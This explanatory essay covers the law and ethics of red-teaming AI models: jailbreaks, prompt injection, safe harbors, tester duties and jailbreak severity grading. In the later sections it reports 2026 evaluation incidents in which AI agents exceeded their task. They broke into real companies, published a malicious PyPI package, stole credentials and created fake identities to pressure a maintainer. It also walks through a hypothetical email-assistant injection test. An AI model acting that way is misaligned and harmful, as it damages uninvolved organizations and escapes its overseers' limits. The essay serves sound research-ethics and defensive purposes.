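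This reading helps Leila. Aster's gate is up for her because she has an account and may send the chatbot prompts, and asking forbidden questions looks more like misuse than entry. But the Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can close a gate or whether a contract can too. It also did not consider a classifier that blocks some answers. A company could argue that the classifier is a gate and that a jailbreak opens it. The counterargument is that the model generates the blocked answer in response to Leila's prompt, so there is no stored answer for her to reach.

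Other kinds of testing carry more risk. If Leila's prompt injection brings up another customer's messages, she has obtained information that was off limits to her on almost any reading of the CFAA. She may also face more risk if she returns after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A banned researcher who opens a second account to finish a study could face the same argument, and would also break Anthropic's rule against getting around a ban.

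Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI has already described adversarial prompting as hacking. When The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. OpenAI made this allegation while defending a copyright suit, not in a CFAA claim against a researcher, so it shows only that a company may be willing to make the argument.

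### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022, the US Justice Department said federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. The department also said that breaking a website's terms of service alone does not justify federal charges.

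The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not stop a company from suing, a state from bringing charges under its own law, or a later administration from changing it. It covers research on security flaws, but lawyers can disagree about whether a chatbot that gives biased or dangerous answers has one. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Her company had asked the department for further guidance.

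Researchers seem well protected from federal charges when they test whether an AI agent leaks passwords. Their protection is less clear when they test whether a model gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group, although Congress hardly had such research in mind when it outlawed hacking.

### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. AI systems include copyrighted software, so a developer could argue that its safeguards count as such measures. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office.

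An existing exemption for security research fits hosted AI models poorly. It covers devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, and computer systems whose owner or operator has authorized the work. Leila can use it to examine her own smart speaker, but it covers testing a chatbot on Aster's servers only if Aster agrees, which Aster has not done.

In June 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne notes that the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee also urged the Copyright Office to extend the existing exemption to AI safety. The Librarian refused the new exemption in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms, including account suspensions, and not from Section 1201.

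The refusal was a smaller setback for researchers than it appears, because its reasoning suggests that much prompt-based testing may not violate Section 1201 at all. They did not get the certainty of a written exemption, but an exemption would not have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

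British researchers have fewer assurances. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a defense for people who access a computer to improve its security. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities and meet certain safeguards. Researchers can't rely on that defense until Parliament changes the law. Even then, a defense written for conventional security research might not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

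The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to what the 2024 study proposed. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, developers should give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access after release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

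Developers that sign the chapter promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure cannot block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of a finding, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger.

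OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta declined. This is probably the clearest improvement among the seven developers in the 2024 study, since the signatories have accepted limits on both lawsuits and account bans.

The promise's main weakness is that it covers only evaluators who receive access under the code, and each developer publishes its own criteria for choosing them. Leila, who has an ordinary subscription, may not qualify. The participants in Anthropic's biology programme may not qualify either, which could explain how a company can sign the code and still ask them to stay silent indefinitely.

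### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne hosts programmes for many organizations, so it can offer them all the same safe harbor wording. In January 2026, it announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which extends an earlier statement for conventional security research to AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). The research it covers includes testing for unintended outputs and for ways around safety measures.

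An organization that adopts HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research promises to treat good-faith research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. HackerOne says the organization should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established practice, but HackerOne does not name anyone to settle the dispute if that fails.

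These terms would fix the part of Anthropic's safe harbor that critics dislike most, since a company could no longer decide on its own whether a researcher acted in good faith. They do less about account bans. The exemption from terms of service might stop a company from punishing a tester, but the framework lacks the appeals process and the duty to restore access that a full technical safe harbor would include.

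HackerOne switches on its older statement by default for every new programme, but organizations choose whether to adopt the AI statement. Once an organization adopts it, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which should make it harder for a company to drop the promise during a dispute.

It is difficult to tell who has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne's announcement ends with a list of well-known customers, including Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs, but they have not necessarily adopted it. Adopters display a badge on their programme pages, so researchers can check one programme at a time. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty terms from May 2026, the AI safe harbor field is blank, which might mean that Anthropic had not adopted it, or only that nobody had filled in the field.

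Adopting the safe harbor also leaves a programme's scope unchanged, so a bounty that excludes jailbreaks still excludes them. HackerOne says elsewhere that protection should apply by default to all good-faith research ethically disclosed to the organization. A jailbreak might therefore be protected even if it earns no payment. Because the guidance is not explicit about this, a researcher should get written confirmation before relying on that protection.

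The safe harbor covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, a serious limit for AI products. Suppose a pharmacy adopts it for a chatbot that runs on Aster's model. If Leila jailbreaks the chatbot, the pharmacy has promised not to sue her, but Aster has made no promise and could block the account through which her prompts arrive. The software company GitHub warns researchers in its own safe harbor that it "cannot bind any third party", and no company's promise can bind a prosecutor.

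### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Developers can reasonably object to all of these promises because a terrorist seeking weapons advice and a researcher testing whether a model gives it may type the same prompts. If a company agrees not to ban researchers, attackers will claim to be researchers. In a summary of the 2024 proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, eight of its authors accept that telling the two apart is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor.

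One reply is that a safe harbor depends on what people do, not on their job title. Anyone who keeps a flaw secret, sells it or uses it loses the protection, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming to be a researcher. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can look back at what the person did. But it works badly for account bans, because when Aster sees a stream of questions about nerve agents, it has to act before it can know whether the user will report a flaw.

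The 2024 study therefore suggests two ways to identify researchers sooner. In one, trusted universities or nonprofits would vouch for them. Each institution would receive access keys, approve its own researchers, and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. As a precedent, the study cites the University of Michigan's role as the intermediary for outside research on Meta's social media data.

Another option is for researchers to register their plans with the company before testing. The registration form would list their affiliation, topic, testing dates and the sensitive subjects they intend to raise. If the company's monitoring flagged an account, staff would compare its activity with the form. They could still suspend the account, but the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within about 30 days.

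Registration reduces the number of claims a company has to investigate. Suppose, as a rough example, that Aster flags 10,000 accounts in a month for seeking weapons advice, and 50 belong to honest researchers. If anyone could claim to be a researcher after being flagged, Aster might have to investigate thousands of claims. If 40 of the researchers had registered beforehand, along with 10 impostors, Aster would have only 50 forms to check. The 10 unregistered researchers would lose their accounts and have to appeal.

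Some companies already have a simple way to identify researchers who test for ordinary security flaws. Participants in Anthropic's security bounty must register with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne username to every request they send, so the company can match the traffic to a known person. A similar label for jailbreak testing would not prove good intentions, but few attackers would want to attach a traceable name to a request for help making a chemical weapon.

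These schemes favor people backed by institutions. One of the study's suggested tests is whether the account belongs to a recognized academic or research body. Many independent jailbreakers would fail this test, and it wouldn't exclude an impostor who holds a university post. The study calls for more empirical research on the trade-offs, and nobody seems to have measured how often attackers pose as researchers or how many dangerous users a ban stops.

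Requiring researchers to register seems justified for the most dangerous topics, because one mistaken exemption could lead to many deaths. Registration is much harder to justify for someone who tests a chatbot for bias or flattery. A person who posed as a researcher to get permission for such tests would gain nothing of value, so a developer could safely exempt this work from its terms altogether.

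### Testing without permission

Whether unapproved testing is wrong depends partly on how much weight to give the terms of service. Leila agreed to Aster's terms, and breaking an agreement is normally a reason for criticism. Unapproved tests can also waste the time of staff who investigate them as real attacks. But she had no chance to negotiate the terms, and the public has an interest in knowing whether the model is safe.

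If researchers need a company's permission to test its model, the company chooses who tests it. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its programmes, and say that applicants without connections may never hear back. This evidence is anecdotal, but companies have an obvious incentive to prefer friendly testers, even if they never consciously act on it.

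Permission matters most when a test can affect other people. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network can disrupt treatment or expose patients' records, and even a well-meaning stranger has no right to take that risk. A jailbreak attempted in the researcher's own session, with no connection to anyone else's data, is much less dangerous during the test itself. The lack of permission seems a fairly weak moral objection to such tests, provided that the researcher handles any dangerous output carefully.

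Asking first is still sensible if the developer offers a real way to do so. It takes little effort, and written permission settles the questions about the contract and the account and removes most of the legal risk. A refusal deserves more weight if the company gives a reason, such as that the test would overload its systems, than if it rejects every request. If a developer never answers, a researcher can reasonably run low-risk tests from her own account, knowing that the company may close it.

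## What testers owe to users, bystanders and the public

A developer can authorize tests of its own model, but it cannot consent for its users or for strangers whose systems a test might reach. Testers therefore have duties even when they have the developer's permission. They should work only with their own accounts and data, stop once they have shown the flaw, avoid disrupting the service, keep dangerous outputs secure, and involve only people who have agreed to take part.

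### Where these duties come from

The usual starting point in computer security is the *Menlo Report*, ethical guidance for computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It takes three principles from the ethics of medical and behavioral research (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part in research. The main reason for the rule that testers use only their own accounts is that they then need nobody else's consent. The principle also protects people who are affected by a study without being its subjects, such as someone whose messages are in another person's inbox.

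Beneficence requires researchers to weigh the likely benefits of a test against its harms, and to keep the harms small. Once a tester has proved that she can read private files, opening more of them does further harm and teaches her almost nothing, so she should stop. The duties to avoid disruption and to secure dangerous outputs have the same basis. Beneficence also requires researchers to plan for harm that happens despite their precautions and to limit the damage, which usually means telling the people affected.

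Justice is about who bears the burdens of research. For example, researchers should not put a small charity at risk just because its weak passwords make it an easy target. The fourth principle is that researchers should obey the law, be open about their methods and take responsibility for the results.

Bounty platforms have adopted similar ideas. HackerOne defines good-faith research much as the US Justice Department does, including the duty to avoid harm, and advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they start.

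Academic conferences enforce these principles to some extent. USENIX Security, one of the main security conferences, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work, and reviewers can reject a paper on ethical grounds. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has authors state in a checklist whether they followed its code of ethics. The checklist also covers ethics board approval for research on people and safeguards for releasing data or models that others could easily misuse. These rules apply only to people who submit papers, so someone who posts a jailbreak on social media or sends it to a bounty programme may never face an ethics review.

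Even a formal ethics review can overlook the people a test affects. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code changes to the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether they would notice. The researchers saw this as a test of the code review process and did not ask the maintainers for consent. The university's ethics board decided that it was not research on human subjects. The maintainers disagreed when they found out, and one of the most senior banned contributions from the university. The researchers withdrew their paper in 2021.

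### Testing an email assistant

Suppose Leila, the researcher in the earlier examples, wants to know whether a prompt injection could make Aster's email assistant send private information to an attacker. The assistant is an AI agent that reads a user's messages and can reply to them.

In one version of the test, Leila opens two accounts, one for the victim and one for the attacker. She fills the victim's inbox with invented messages and puts a marker in one of them, a random string of 12 characters that appears nowhere else. She then uses the attacker's account to send the victim an email containing a planted instruction, and waits to see whether the marker arrives in that account.

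The marker proves the flaw just as well as a real secret would. If each character is one of 16 digits and letters, there are about 280 trillion possible strings, so the assistant could hardly have produced the right one by chance. If Leila uses a new marker for each attempt, she can tell which email worked. She can also send some ordinary emails to check that the assistant doesn't reveal markers without an attack.

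To protect other people, she removes all contacts from both accounts and disconnects any calendar or payment service, so that a hijacked assistant has nobody else to write to and no money to spend. She also spaces out her attempts so that they do not slow the service. If she planted the instruction in a web page, she would need to restrict access to the page, because other people's agents might otherwise read it and follow the instruction.

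Because Aster needs a success rate, Leila has to keep testing after the first success, which is when the duty to stop usually applies in conventional security testing. She can limit the testing by choosing the number of attempts in advance. If she makes 50 and the marker arrives 15 times, the success rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. Another 500 attempts would narrow that interval, but Aster needs to fix the problem either way.

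In the other version of the test, Leila sends the same email to a stranger who uses the assistant. If the attack works, she receives part of that person's correspondence, which might include a medical result or a letter from a lawyer. Neither the stranger nor the people who wrote the messages agreed to this. Leila can delete the text, but she will already have read it, and copies may remain in Aster's logs. Aster might also have to report a data breach. HackerOne warns that some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable breach, and that a clear statement authorizing the research may help to distinguish it from one. Such a statement would probably not help much here, because Aster could not have authorized Leila to read a customer's mail.

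Testing on the stranger's inbox also produces worse evidence. If nothing comes back, Leila cannot tell whether the assistant resisted the attack, a spam filter caught the email, or the stranger had switched the assistant off. She can get most of the realism of a long, messy inbox by adding a few thousand invented messages to her own test account. Borrowing a friend's inbox would solve only part of the consent problem, because the friend's correspondents have not agreed to the test.

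A careful test can still reach someone else's data by accident. If that happens, Leila should stop at once, even if she has made fewer than the 50 attempts allowed. She should note the time and the type of data without opening more of it, tell Aster, and delete her copy once Aster confirms that it has what it needs.

### Keeping dangerous outputs secure

In a jailbreak test, the main danger to the public comes from the model's answer, so the tester should obtain as little dangerous material as she can. If a model normally refuses even textbook questions about toxic chemicals, an answer to one of them may be enough to show that its refusals fail. To show that it gives serious help with weapons, she may need a more specific answer, but she can stop once the answer clearly goes beyond general knowledge, without getting the remaining steps.

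She should encrypt whatever she keeps, limit access to the people who need it, and set a date for deleting it. She should not paste it into another company's chatbot to check its accuracy, since that would create another copy on servers she does not control. A first report can contain redacted samples, as Barton-Cooper's did, and she can send the full answers once the developer provides a secure channel.

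A chemist cannot judge a redacted answer if the important parts are missing, so someone with the right training may have to read the whole text. That person should know what it contains and agree to read it. One or two such readers are usually enough. What to leave out of the eventual publication is a separate question.

### Child sexual abuse material

Researchers can usually keep evidence of a dangerous output if they store it safely, but having or sending child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can be a crime whatever the motive. Longpre and colleagues treat findings of real or synthetic CSAM as strict-liability cases, and consider image and video generators particularly prone to producing it.

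US law punishes people who knowingly possess the material, so "strict liability" is a slightly loose description of it. Someone who receives an image without knowing what it is has not committed that offense, but once she knows, a research purpose does not excuse keeping it. The federal statute has a narrow defense for someone who possessed fewer than three images and let nobody except law enforcement see them. She must also have promptly taken reasonable steps to destroy them, or promptly reported them to law enforcement and given it access. A researcher who saved a folder of examples for her report, or emailed one to the developer, could not rely on this defense.

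Laws differ between countries, so a researcher who encounters such material should get legal advice quickly. As a cautious rule, she can write down facts about the output but should not copy it.

| Usually safe to record and report | Do not save or send |
|---|---|
| The product, the model version, and the date and time | The image or video, even if blurred or encrypted |
| The account and conversation identifiers | Screenshots or screen recordings |
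| A brief, factual description in words | Copies for colleagues, journalists or the developer |
| The location of the material, for the authorities only | Links in public posts or ordinary flaw reports |

The prompt also needs careful handling, because someone else could use it to produce the same material. The researcher should offer it to the authorities and let them decide how to receive it. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children takes reports through its CyberTipline; in the United Kingdom, the Internet Watch Foundation takes them. Among existing forms, Longpre and colleagues credit only the AI Incident Database's with CSAM guidance, though Google directs researchers to its separate process for reporting illegal content.

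Nobody should try to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as a test without specific legal authority. Even developers and charities have faced this legal barrier. In November 2025, the UK government proposed a law that would let it authorize selected AI developers and child protection organizations to check whether models can produce CSAM.

### Professional tests that reached outsiders in 2026

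Leila controls both email accounts, so she has a good idea of where her test ends. This is harder to know in a cyber evaluation, where a developer or contractor asks an AI agent to break into a simulated network. In 2026, agents in several of these tests attacked real organizations that had not agreed to take part.

After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic found six test runs in which Claude had broken into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and that the six affected three organizations. All six involved an environment from Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several large developers. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the access was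 open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude broke into the company, extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry for Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude stole credentials from that company and used them to get further into its infrastructure. In the remaining run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

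Anthropic began its review on July 23, identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27. It reached two of them, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on July 30. Anthropic moved quickly once it looked, but the earliest incidents dated from April, so the victims had gone up to almost four months without a warning. Anthropic also told the PyPI team. It does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package, whom it may not have been able to identify.

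The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse classifiers, because it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The attempt resembles the Minnesota experiment, except that no researcher had decided to deceive anyone.

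AISI identifies several failures of its own. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. Some prompts wrongly implied that the agents had to go beyond the task's scope to solve it, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. The institute ended every run within an hour of the alert.

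Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties, but its main account gives no dates for any of these notices. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. That seems right if harm means damage to a computer system, but the maintainers still had to spend time fending off an attack.

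### Meta, Google and Irregular

Irregular's environment was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all attributed their cases to a misconfiguration. On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had unintended internet access and exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Reports of Meta's statement do not give the date of the breach or of any notice to the victim. Meta promised a "full retrospective", according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

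Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. One had the same name as the fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password to get in. In the other two cases, web searches led it to public repositories containing working credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular told the AI developers about the problem in late July. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, later said the three companies had also learned of the breaches, but she did not say when. Google said it had notified the authorities too.

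The public found out only on September 18, when Google confirmed a report in the Wall Street Journal. Google said it had not needed to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This is a weak reason for silence, since Gemini stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems. Public accounts also help find other victims. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published an account, and within two days it found intrusions that had gone unnoticed since April.

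In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that its staff chose a fictional company name without realizing that it matched a real domain. It says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot. It also says it ensured that the affected parties were notified, but gives no dates. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticized the postmortem's lack of dates and verifiable details. He added that Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems could mislead readers, because its customers are the AI developers, not the organizations that the models attacked.

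Some of this was avoidable. Internet standards have reserved addresses ending in .test since 1999, so a fictional company with such an address cannot share it with a real one. But a model might then recognize the exercise as artificial, making the results less realistic. Such an address also would not have prevented the two Google breaches that began with a web search. Blocking every connection the test does not need and watching the rest in real time is more reliable. AISI is now introducing tighter network controls and live monitoring. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, but that access can be limited to approved addresses.

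Hiring a contractor does not relieve a developer of its duties to the people its model affects. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Some lawmakers want binding rules. In an August letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for evaluations of the most advanced models.

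### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

A developer can take a long time to tell a victim about a breach it has discovered, as an incident in Australia shows. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

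OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. Some of the later delay was on the Australian side, because the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

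Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI has since said it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It acknowledged it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

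The known dates allow a rough comparison with the other cases.

| Case | From the event to its discovery | From discovery to notifying the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest incidents | 3 days |
| AISI | Up to 3 days | No date published |
| Meta | No date published | No date published |
| Google | About 2 to 3 months, if Google learned from Irregular | No date published |
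| OpenAI (Medicare) | At most 8 weeks | At least 4 weeks |

OpenAI already had a policy for telling other organizations about flaws, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), and did not clearly break it. The policy covers vulnerabilities OpenAI finds in other organizations' software, including through its own use of their systems. Staff first validate a finding, and a security engineer reviews the report. OpenAI then generally follows the recipient's procedure for receiving reports, so an email to a tip-off inbox was consistent with the policy. The policy sets no deadline for this first notice and does not commit OpenAI to strict timelines for publication.

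However, OpenAI wrote the policy for a different situation. When its staff find a bug while reviewing code, they usually haven't harmed anyone and can spend a few weeks confirming it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's own agent had already exploited the flaw. Services Australia needed to know about the intrusion so that it could check what the agent had done and whether anyone else had got in the same way. The policy does not mention intrusions by OpenAI's agents, but it does let OpenAI share information with government cybersecurity bodies in some circumstances. Contacting the Australian Signals Directorate would probably have got a faster response than writing to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

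Delay can also destroy evidence. By Albanese's dates, Australia's notice arrived 84 days after the breach. If an agency keeps its server logs for 90 days, a notice that late leaves six days to save the logs from the day of the breach.

The first notice can be short and corrected later, so OpenAI could have sent one even if it was still reviewing an enormous number of runs and some details might have been wrong or missing. The notice needs to identify the system, the date, how the agent got in and what it is known to have touched, and give the name of someone who will answer questions. Under the EU's data protection law, an organization generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, and can supply further details in stages. That law probably did not apply to the Medicare portal, but the time limit is realistic, since Anthropic notified its victims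 three days after identifying the incidents.

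## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

How fast a developer responds to a finding depends largely on how serious it thinks the finding is. That judgment also often determines the reward and the length of the embargo, and occasionally whether a government intervenes. In software, vendors and researchers can use a common scale, CVSS, when they disagree about severity. Jailbreaks have no accepted equivalent, so developers mostly judge the severity of reports about their own models.

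A dangerous jailbreak that is graded too low may stay open for months and earn its finder very little. Too high a grade may lead a developer to block useful work, or a government to force a product off the market over a minor problem. Anthropic believes the US government did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The case is probably the best-documented dispute over a jailbreak's severity, although Anthropic wrote most of the documents.

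### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the US government.

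Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The directive barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

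On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and CyberScoop expects this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that, during its own preparation, a request for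 recent research on jailbreaks triggered the safeguards, and Anthropic's system passed the conversation to an older model.

### What the parties say about the Amazon report

The government has said little in public about its reasons. Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the national security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. An unnamed senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That complaint is about the company's conduct and could be justified even if the jailbreak was minor. Nobody has published enough about the exchanges between June 9 and June 12 for outsiders to judge it.

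When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The statement does not include the results of the analysis. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record on AI illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

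Amazon does not appear to have published the report or its own account of the events, so the report's findings are public mainly through Anthropic. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its first statement, written on the day of the directive, Anthropic mentioned a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities but not the exploit code.

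Anthropic's main defense is that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It says many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether eight other models could produce the exploit demonstration, and says all of them could. The weakest of the eight was probably Claude Haiku 4.5.

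These results are plausible, but Anthropic has not published the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. The closest thing to an outside check comes from the bug bounty expert Katie Moussouris, who, according to Resilient Cyber, discussed on a podcast her review of parts of the report. Resilient Cyber appears to cite her in support of Anthropic's view. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also considers the jailbreak minor at most, but admits knowing very little about the specifics.

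Anthropic's verdict is in some tension with its rules for cyber requests. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other models can already find it, but still blocks many such requests as a precaution, a buffer it calls its safety margin. Exploit development is in a higher-risk group that Anthropic intends to block, and the published list has no exception for exploits that other models can write. But Anthropic describes everything in the Amazon report as routine defensive work. This may be fair, since defenders often write a short demonstration to prove that a bug is real, but an outsider who applied the published categories could have graded the exploit code more severely.

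The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, could have settled some of this. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. CAISI does not appear to have published that opinion. Even if Anthropic reports it accurately, the opinion is about the safeguards as a whole, which can be strong overall and still have a serious weakness.

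Anthropic also says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified this figure, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general opinion to CAISI. The figure therefore seems to have no independent confirmation.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Just after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company whose researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak is helping to decide how to grade future ones. Anthropic wants the scale to give developers and governments common terms for discussing jailbreaks, and plans to use it to decide how urgently to respond. It says it will begin deploying preliminary defenses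 against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it confirms their severity.

A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four measures.

| Measure | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
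| Breadth: how many kinds of attack the technique helps with | It works on only one vulnerability | It works across many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization: how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

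Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if it helps an expert hacker than if it helps only a novice. A jailbreak could be trivial to use and give only textbook advice, or it could take weeks of careful prompting and then produce work that few human hackers could match. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because someone with expertise has to separate the useful answers from the rest.

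If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise, the reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, up to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If "several" meant four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from ordinary tutorials.

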